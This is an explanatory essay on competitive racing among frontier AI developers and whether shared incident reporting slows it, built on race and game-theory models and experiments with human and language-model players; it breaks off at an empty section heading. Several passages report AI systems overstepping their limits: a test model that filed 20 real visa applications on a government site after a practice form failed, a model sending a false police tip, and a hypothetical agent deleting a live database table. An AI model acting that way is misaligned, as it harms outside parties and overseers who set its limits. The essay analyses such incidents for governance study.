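# Racing between AI developers, and whether shared incident reporting reduces it

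## The race to deploy and the case for sharing incidents

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as a subset of foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and serve as the base for many applications. Its examples of frontier models in March 2025 came from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI.

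AI developers compete to release more capable models. This competition becomes a race to deploy when being first, or not being last, is worth enough that developers spend less time and money on safety to release sooner. One proposed remedy is shared incident reporting, which is any arrangement that passes what one developer learns from a failure or near miss to the others, directly or through a third party such as a government agency. It is fairly easy to see how this might prevent accidents, but much less obvious how it would slow a race.

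### What developers race for, and what safety costs them

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual rewards for being first with a technology. The leader can win a larger share of the market and keep it, because customers find it hard to switch. It can also get scarce hardware, data and researchers before its competitors. Capital is another reward, since training frontier models is expensive and investors like a leader. The most speculative reward is a breakthrough so large that the next best system would be years behind, which would let its owner undermine competitors or seize resources. Even without such a breakthrough, companies that are continually trying to stay ahead of each other have a reason to hurry.

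Companies that enter a market later can free-ride on the leader's research, and they know more about the market and the rules. Askell and colleagues concede that these advantages may outweigh the leader's, and they describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, where moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Safety work takes money and time, and in a race the time matters more. A careful developer curates its data, tests the system, studies its likely social effects and sometimes does new research to make it reliable. It also has to be willing to hold back a release, or to abandon a project that fails its tests. The staff and computing power this takes could have gone into building the next model sooner. (Safety work may speed development up a little, but the argument holds as long as other uses of the same resources would speed it up more.) Safety can also mean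 a less capable product or lost revenue, as when a company limits the speed of a self-driving car or declines to build a lucrative kind of facial recognition. Askell and colleagues argue for these effects from the economics of product safety and do not measure them.

A race to the bottom starts when one company moves effort from testing to speed, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others reduce their own testing to catch up. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier systems.

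Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers' reactions have made drug companies pay for much of the harm their failures cause. AI developers face weaker versions of all three. The formal race models describe how the pressure to race changes with the number of competitors and the gaps between them.

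### Incidents, near misses and capability assessments

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks through limits its operator set. For example, a coding agent (an AI system that runs commands on its own instead of only suggesting them) might delete a table from a company's live database. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, such as when the agent issues the same command and a permission check happens to stop it.

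The term control incident comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the current administration's name for AI. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and these actions compromise the rules or safeguards the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker steers an agent with hidden instructions, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information, while in a control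 incident the source of the problem is the AI system, so one event can be both.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

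Definitions of an incident vary outside this guidance. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main ones in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They found that the definitions used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, and the EU's AI Act require harm to have happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts harms and near misses as incidents.

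This disagreement is partly about wording, but it determines what developers would have to send each other. Hoefer argues for including near misses because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, agrees that near misses can matter for safety but thinks voluntary channels generally suit them better. It worries that an overly broad duty to report would discourage companies from volunteering early warnings.

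A capability assessment measures a model's abilities, including dangerous ones, whether or not the developer has released the model. One example is a test of whether a model can find and exploit an unknown software flaw without human help.

An incident report describes a failure, while a capability assessment shows how far a developer has got, and this difference matters a great deal for racing. A competitor that reads about an agent leaving its practice environment can check its own test set-up, but it learns mainly that it is behind when it reads that an unreleased model outperforms everything on the market.

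In practice the two kinds of information overlap. Even the visa report reveals a modest ability, since the model found a live government form and submitted it unaided. A report that a model had broken out of a well-defended test system would reveal far more. Existing arrangements also cover both kinds of information. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and "capabilities of concern" with potential for large-scale harm. It was unclear how the companies used the agreement.

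### Where the proposal comes from

Askell and colleagues, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, supplied the general argument: developers can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. They put it as a simple game. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability $p$ that its rival will be careful. Let $a$ be the developer's payoff if both are careful, $b$ if it alone is careful, $c$ if it cuts corners while the rival is careful, and $d$ if both cut corners. Being careful is the better choice when

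$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b \;>\; p\,c + (1-p)\,d.$$

The paper's five conditions for cooperation each correspond to one of the five letters. Developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more (higher $p$), gain more from shared care (higher $a$), lose less when they are careful and a rival cheats (higher $b$), gain less by cheating when a rival is careful (lower $c$), and expect a worse outcome if everyone is careless (lower $d$).

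Suppose, for illustration, that $a=4$, $b=0$, $c=3$ and $d=1$. A developer should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If $b$ rises to 0.5, so that being the only careful developer is less bad, the threshold falls to about 33%. But if $b$ stays at 0 and $c$ rises to 5, cutting corners while the rival is careful becomes better than both being careful. The expected payoff from cutting corners is then exactly 1 higher than from being careful, whatever the value of $p$. In a single round, information that only reassures developers about each other can't change that, so something has to change the payoffs. Real developers interact repeatedly, which helps because each can reward or punish what the other did last time.

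OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, names four strategies: communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, increased transparency, and incentives to meet standards. Sharing incident reports is not among them, and the closest strategy is increased transparency. Askell and colleagues write that, without regulation, companies need to be able to show one another that they are following appropriate norms. They favour increasing transparency gradually, so that no company has to risk much at any one step.

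A year later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explicitly recommended that developers share AI incidents with a broad audience, use common databases as these matured, and make such sharing routine. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) described incident sharing as itself a "classic collective action problem", because a developer that reports its own failures damages its reputation and has little reason to do so unless it trusts competitors to report theirs. It suggested anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party as a solution. By July 2026, incident sharing had wide support among specialists. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

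The usual argument for sharing incidents is that it helps people learn from failures. The claim that it would also reduce racing appears explicitly in the comments to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. It ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts, who rated only the risks they knew about. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics, the study's name for racing, would lead to catastrophe within five years if nothing new was done. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. With "pragmatic mitigations", they estimated the chance at about 7%.

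The study gives no grounds for crediting any of that fall to incident sharing, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures work and described the mitigations so briefly that different experts may have imagined quite different policies. One anonymous expert thought there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics". The expert's main suggestion was an insurance company owned by the developers, through which they would police each other and set minimum standards. The expert also suggested that governments could help by facilitating incident reporting and information sharing between competing developers or insurers, but was less certain about the international level. A second expert mentioned incident reporting as one of several measures against dangerous capabilities, alongside controls on computing power and compulsory testing before release. The support for a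 cooling effect is therefore one person's judgement, which offers a plausible mechanism but no data.

### Two claims and five routes

The first expert spoke of cooling the race and avoiding acute catastrophes together, but these are separate claims that are easy to confuse: that sharing incidents prevents accidents at a given pace of development, and that it reduces the pace itself or the corner-cutting that goes with it.

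Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that shared reports cut the chance of a serious accident by 20% per release. If developers then feel safer and release 25% more often, the expected number of serious accidents stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The first claim would be true, but the extra releases would cancel the benefit. The second claim could be true without the first if developers found no usable technical lessons in the reports but became convinced that their rivals were testing properly, and so were willing to test for longer themselves.

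A report can affect the race by at least five routes:

- *Learning*: a developer reads how another's safeguard failed and repairs the same weakness before its own model fails.
- *A rival's inference about progress*: the report reveals what the model was able to do, and a competitor that concludes it is behind speeds up its own research.
- *Mutual assurance*: a steady exchange of candid reports lets each developer see that the others are keeping up their safety work, which weakens the fear that caution means losing.
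- *Penalties*: the report gives regulators, courts, customers and insurers grounds to make carelessness expensive, and gives the company a reason to keep quiet next time.
- *Softened competition*: rivals who regularly discuss their failures may start to compete less hard, which slows the race but can harm customers and break antitrust law.

In the game, learning raises $a$ and $b$ by making care easier. Assurance raises $p$, and penalties lower $c$ and $d$. Softer competition also lowers $c$, by shrinking the gain from getting ahead. If a competitor discovers that it is behind, however, waiting looks worse to it, which lowers $b$ and works against these effects.

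Even assurance that a rival is being cautious can backfire. Askell and colleagues point out in a footnote that in some games each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. A developer in that position has more reason to rush as it grows surer that its rival is testing slowly, because it has a chance to get ahead.

### What one would measure

The natural way to test the claim about accidents is to measure how often one developer suffers a failure that another has already reported. If sharing works by helping developers learn from each other's failures, these repeats should become rarer.

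The claim about racing needs different measures. One is testing time, counted from when a developer finishes a model until it launches. Another is whether a developer relaxes its safeguards after a rival's launch, for instance by dropping a planned test or weakening a published commitment. For both, the useful comparison is between developers who receive the reports and those who don't, or between the same developers before and after sharing begins.

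All of these measures can mislead. A company may spend less time on testing because it has automated its tests without becoming less careful, so one also has to know which tests it ran. A company that relaxes a safeguard a week after a rival's launch may have done so because the safeguard turned out to be useless, and the timing may be a coincidence.

Counting repeats is hard because there is no agreed way to tell when two events are the same failure. Sidhu and colleagues list this among their open problems. Better detection also increases the number of recorded incidents, even if the systems are no worse. Detection is still patchy. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services.

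Developers can also be slow to notice incidents, which delays sharing. In another episode Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company noticed only in late September. During those two months, no one else could have learned from it through a reporting scheme.

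## Why competition leads developers to trade safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published as a journal article in 2016, presents the best-known formal model of this trade. The model is simple enough that readers can see where each result comes from. In it, the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, which complicates the hope that sharing information will calm a race.

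### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so any increase in safety slows the team by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner builds its AI. If the winner's safety level is $s$, the AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster that hurts everyone with probability $1-s$.

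A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The word is a little misleading for companies, because $e$ measures how much a company loses when a rival succeeds first, not how well their staff get on.

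Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. How safe can the leader afford to be? That depends on what would tempt the follower. If the follower stays behind a leader with safety $s$, it gets $1-e$ whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth $s(1-e)$ on average. To overtake, it has to make up the gap by being less safe than the leader by slightly more than $\Delta$. It would then win with a safety level of about $s-\Delta$, and that is also its expected payoff. Overtaking is worth it when

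$$s-\Delta \;>\; s(1-e), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can raise its safety to $\Delta/e$ before the follower has a reason to undercut it. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader's safety is $\Delta/e$ or 1, whichever is smaller.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the paper's formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Both safety levels are also consistent with the follower's incentives. At enmity 0.5, the follower gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by staying behind and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 by overtaking, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the follower would overtake, because it would get almost 0.5 by doing so and 0.4 by staying behind.

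How much care the leading team takes over safety depends on how far ahead it is, not on how capable either team is. Two excellent teams that are almost level therefore take almost no precautions.

A small change to the model, which Armstrong and colleagues do not make, shows how lessons from incidents could affect the race. If developers shared what they learned from failures, and this halved the speed each gives up for a given level of safety, the follower would have to cut its safety by 0.6 instead of 0.3 to close the same gap. At enmity 1, the leader could then choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%. The leader would still give up 0.3 in speed, because that is all its lead allows. If safety reduced speed by even less, the leader would reach complete safety and also go faster.

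The model also treats safety as something a team acquires once, although much of it is knowledge that builds up over time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that developers who hurry spend less time with systems at each level of capability, and so learn less about making them safe before the next level arrives. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes this loss of learning time in a model where safety research lowers the danger at every later level of capability. In that model, a laboratory at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research. Safety research can continue during a pause in capability research, a benefit the simpler model leaves out.

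### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's.

Take two teams that know nothing. They have no reason to behave differently, so they choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. If one of them trims its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of the rival is worth $s \times e$. The price is an extra disaster risk of $\varepsilon$ in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the price balance when

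$$s=\frac{\mu}{2e}.$$

With $\mu=2$ and enmity 1, this comes to complete safety. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind improves its odds only slightly by cutting safety a little. But a team that knows it is 0.01 behind could turn certain defeat into certain victory with a tiny cut, and the leader knows this too.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
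|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, $\mu=2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, $\mu=1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, $\mu=2$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public information. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that teams were in effect ignorant of their own abilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies that test their own models every week aren't ignorant in this way, so their choice is between keeping results private and letting rivals see them. According to the paper's abstract, danger grows the more teams know, but its formulas show exceptions. At enmity 0.5 in the table, publishing everything is safer than keeping it private. With two teams and $\mu$ smaller than $e$, so that precautions matter a lot for who wins, public information is safer than private information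 at any enmity below 1.

Keeping capabilities private is safer than making them public when $\mu$ is large. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the outcome is dangerous when every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, however strong the teams are. Weak teams are common when $\mu$ is small, but they become rare faster than close races do as $\mu$ becomes large.

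The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption. In its model, two states compete and a higher score only makes victory more likely, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is 1, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time. When it is 50, that state wins more than 99% of the time, which is close to the original model.

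One paper found that revealing rivals' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less, while those who learn that they are close may cut precautions. The second effect dominates only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Otherwise, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each developer knowing only its own. The paper mentions Albert Einstein, who later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

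Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when developers must search widely for an idea that works. It is unclear which case AI resembles, because frontier developers both train larger models by familiar methods, which looks more like the first case, and invent new methods, which looks more like the second.

Two other assumptions of the model matter for shared incident reporting. First, teams choose their safety levels once and at the same time, so no team can see a rival slow down and then respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points this out and presents a model in which firms can observe each other. Second, teams can learn only about capability, and an incident report may reveal very little about that. The finding therefore supports caution about sharing capability assessments much more than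 caution about sharing incident reports.

### When assurance is enough

A developer might also learn whether its rival is being careful. How much this helps depends on which of two games they are playing.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries, but the same arithmetic can be applied to two companies. Each side either develops at a normal pace or races, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. Coming first is worth $A$ and coming second is worth $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the slower side has a smaller chance, $x$. If either side races, both lose $h$ because of the added danger.

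Let $A=10$, $B=2$ and $x=0.25$. If both go slowly, each expects $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$. A side that races alone expects $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 2 = 8$, minus $h$. When the added danger is small, say $h=1$, the payoffs are as follows, with the developer's own first and the rival's second:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Developer races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

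This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing pays more if the rival slows (7 against 6) and also if the rival races (5 against 3), so both race and get 5 each, although both would have preferred 6. If $h$ is 3, the table changes:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Developer races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now the best reply to a slow rival is to slow down, and the best reply to a racing rival is still to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Abraham and colleagues use the broader term coordination game. The switch happens where the cost of racing equals the gain from racing against a slow rival:

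$$h=(0.5-x)(A-B),$$

which is 2 with these numbers.

In the stag hunt, a developer should slow down if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Evidence that raises its confidence from 50% to 90% is therefore enough to make it slow down, without a fine or treaty. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developer still races after seeing the same evidence, which only raises its expected payoff from racing from 6 to 6.8.

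Information about the danger, by contrast, can turn one game into the other. Suppose both developers believe that $h$ is 1, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. If a series of incidents convinces them that $h$ is 3, they are then in a stag hunt. This seems to me the most promising way for incident reports to reduce racing, as opposed to accidents, but it works only if both developers believe the reports and each knows that the other does.

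Fear alone doesn't end a race that is already under way. Once the rival is racing, both sides lose $h$ whatever the developer does, so $h$ doesn't affect its choice. Racing is worth 2 more to the developer than slowing down, whether $h$ is 3 or 300. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, where players race however large the catastrophe is.

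Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the game run in rounds until someone reaches AGI, with some profit in each round before that. Both sides go slowly until one of them races, and then both race for good. In an example that uses the first table again, each side earns 1 per round if both go slowly and 0.8 if both race, while a side that races alone earns 2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, staying slow is worth 15 and racing first is worth about 13.5. At a 50% chance, staying slow is worth 7 and racing first 7.4, so each side has a reason to race. Restraint is easier when AGI seems far away, and it depends on each side being able to tell when the other has started to race.

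### Racing for a prize of negative value

The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

They also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does so only if the market is below a critical size, but that firms still race when the market is larger. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

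A hypothetical example shows how racing can be rational for a firm despite the risk. Suppose a working AI is worth 10 to the firm that wins the race and 0 to its rivals, while a catastrophe is worth −20 to everyone. If the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever builds the AI, winning is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 to the firm, which is worse than the 0 it would get if nobody built anything. But if the firm drops out and a rival wins, it gets 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 20 = −8, so it stays in the race.

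In the example, each firm would stop if it were sure the others would, as in a stag hunt, because −2 is worse than 0. But a firm left alone in the field would have far more time for safety. If that cut the chance of catastrophe to 10%, carrying on would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and each firm would again be tempted to continue after the others stopped.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces the risk of catastrophe when the number of competitors is below the critical size and increases it when the number is above. With few competitors, a firm with more resources can increase both safety and speed, so limiting computing power could raise the risk.

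The result most relevant to sharing is that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Askell and colleagues raised the opposite possibility, that competitors would see a rival's caution as an opportunity to get ahead. Incident reports are at best partial evidence of such a commitment, because a company can report its failures candidly and still release models as fast as it can. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive all their results from assumptions about incentives, and the critical number of firms in the real industry is unknown.

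### Is there a race at all?

Some critics accept that developers are hurrying but deny that racing is each developer's best choice whatever its rivals do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against people such as the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Suppose a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, and the status quo is worth 0. If the rival has stopped, building AI alone has a positive expected value only when the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Anyone who puts the chance higher should prefer to stop as long as the other side does, which makes the game a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

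Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the fact that people are racing does not show that racing serves their interests. She compares developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether there is treasure or an army inside. Seeing its neighbours pull in horses gives a city no obvious reason to want the biggest one.

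Some remarks by company leaders fit the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, however, and Amodei's worry about enforcement suggests that he expects someone to be tempted to break the agreement. In a pure stag hunt, nobody would be tempted once everyone was sure that the others would pause.

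The main weakness of the stag-hunt reply is that developers may disagree about the danger. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% will want to race even if its rivals have stopped, and its more worried competitors will then race as well. Restraint is also harder to sustain with more rivals. If a developer has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is only about 66%, just under the two-thirds that the stag hunt above required from a single rival.

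A more radical objection is that there is nothing to win. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI has no finish line and that a lead is hard to keep because knowledge leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, it said little about the method. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Customers also switch easily between models. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares AI to electricity, which made Edison rich but spread to every developed country without changing the balance of power.

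Much of this argument is about the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, policy circles in Washington adopted the idea that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American policy meant to win a race could help create one. Arbel and Tokson give the same warning, and expect that companies would balance speed and safety more carefully without such a policy.

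These are good reasons to doubt that one country will gain a permanent lead in AI, but weaker reasons to think that companies feel no pressure. A company can cut its testing to win a year's worth of customers and investors, and a lead that lasts only months may make the next release more urgent. Arbel and Tokson also accept that AI that improves itself could be an exception to their view that leads are short. They doubt that it would give a lasting advantage unless the returns were exponential, and they expect hardware and electricity to limit those returns. A developer that disagrees has a reason to race, and will cut the same corners even if it is mistaken.

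Cooperation is easier to sustain if the race has no finish line. Developers would then compete repeatedly, with no final prize large enough to justify betraying the others once and losing all the later benefits of cooperation. They would still face pressure to cut corners, but one developer's restraint would have some value if its rivals could see it.

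## How AI developers respond to their rivals

Race models predict how a developer should respond to its rivals if it weighs its payoffs correctly. Real people may weigh theirs incorrectly, and the most direct evidence of how they behave comes from an experiment with paid volunteers. Evidence about AI companies is less complete. They have written down how rivals affect some of their safety rules, but they publish very little about how long they spend on testing.

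### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more straight away. A player's points for one round were:

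| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had taken more steps when the race ended won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

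Under these rules, even a tiny lead makes a large difference to a player's score. Take a nine-round race in the 90% group. If both players always choose Safe, each gets 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. If both always choose Unsafe, each earns 68 points but has only a 10% chance of keeping them, for an average of 6.8. But a player who chooses Unsafe once, against someone who never does, wins the whole prize by half a step and averages about 99 points after allowing for the 10% chance of a setback. This race is highly decisive in the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who found that knowing a rival's position can do harm under that condition.

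Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how that player raced. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their taste for risk did not predict how they raced.

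The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between this group and the 60% group is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other factors.

Players were more likely to switch from Safe to Unsafe when their rival had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players, after their predictions had failed. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 83% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe than if the rival had chosen Safe (the coefficient is 0.607, and $e^{0.607} \approx 1.83$). For a player with a 50% chance of switching after a rival's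 Safe choice, this corresponds to a chance of about 65% after an Unsafe choice.

A player's position in the race mattered less than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

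The statistical model that the researchers registered in advance gives weaker results. It adjusts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. With that adjustment, the odds of a player making an unsafe move are only about a third higher after a rival's unsafe move (p = 0.057). Two players who copy each other's unsafe moves look much like two players who were both reckless from the start, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is a response to the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the figures as the effect of one round on the next.

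### Telling a player that it is behind

Suppose two players have both just chosen Safe, and each would choose Unsafe half the time if they were level. If one is half a step ahead, the researchers estimate that the follower chooses Unsafe about 54% of the time and the leader about 46%. Showing both players their positions would shift unsafe play from the leader to the follower and leave the total roughly unchanged. A message that reached only the follower, such as news that a competitor has a better unreleased model, would increase the total.

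This calculation assumes that players who don't know their positions behave as if they were level. The experiment can't test that assumption, because both players always saw both positions, along with each other's last move, earnings and accumulated risk.

The results are somewhat more encouraging about reports that show how careful a rival is. Players tended to choose Unsafe less often when they saw a rival choose Safe, and more often when they saw it choose Unsafe. If companies behaved like these players, a candid report that a developer had kept its safeguards running would reduce racing. A report that it had switched them off could tempt rivals to do the same, even if it also taught them something useful about safety.

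Companies differ from these players in ways that could matter a great deal. The race involved only two players and lasted a few minutes. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could also hurt competitors and the public. A company's managers answer to customers, regulators and their own staff. They also have months to think about a decision that a volunteer had two minutes to make.

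### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with language models as players (*Humans Are More Diverse*). The table shows how often some of the players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, and which piece of information best predicted their choices after the first round.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
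|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single one |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano and the human players had almost the same average, but the humans mostly reacted to each other, while the rival's last move was a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano would do.

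Game theory does not predict the human results well either. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population that uses four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. Pham and colleagues report that, at its main settings, the simulation predicts about 99% unsafe play in the 10% group, 98% in the 60% group and 2% in the 90% group. The human figures were 64%, 56% and 56%, and the simulation comes close to them only when it includes a lot of random behaviour.

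There is also some doubt about whether language models understand the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The researchers did not run this test on the models in the table. Among the models they tested with different instructions, changing the description of the player's attitude to risk from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. The researchers call their findings exploratory.

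This weakens the case for generalising from the human players, because players with identical payoffs can respond to their rivals in very different ways. It does not show how a company would act.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

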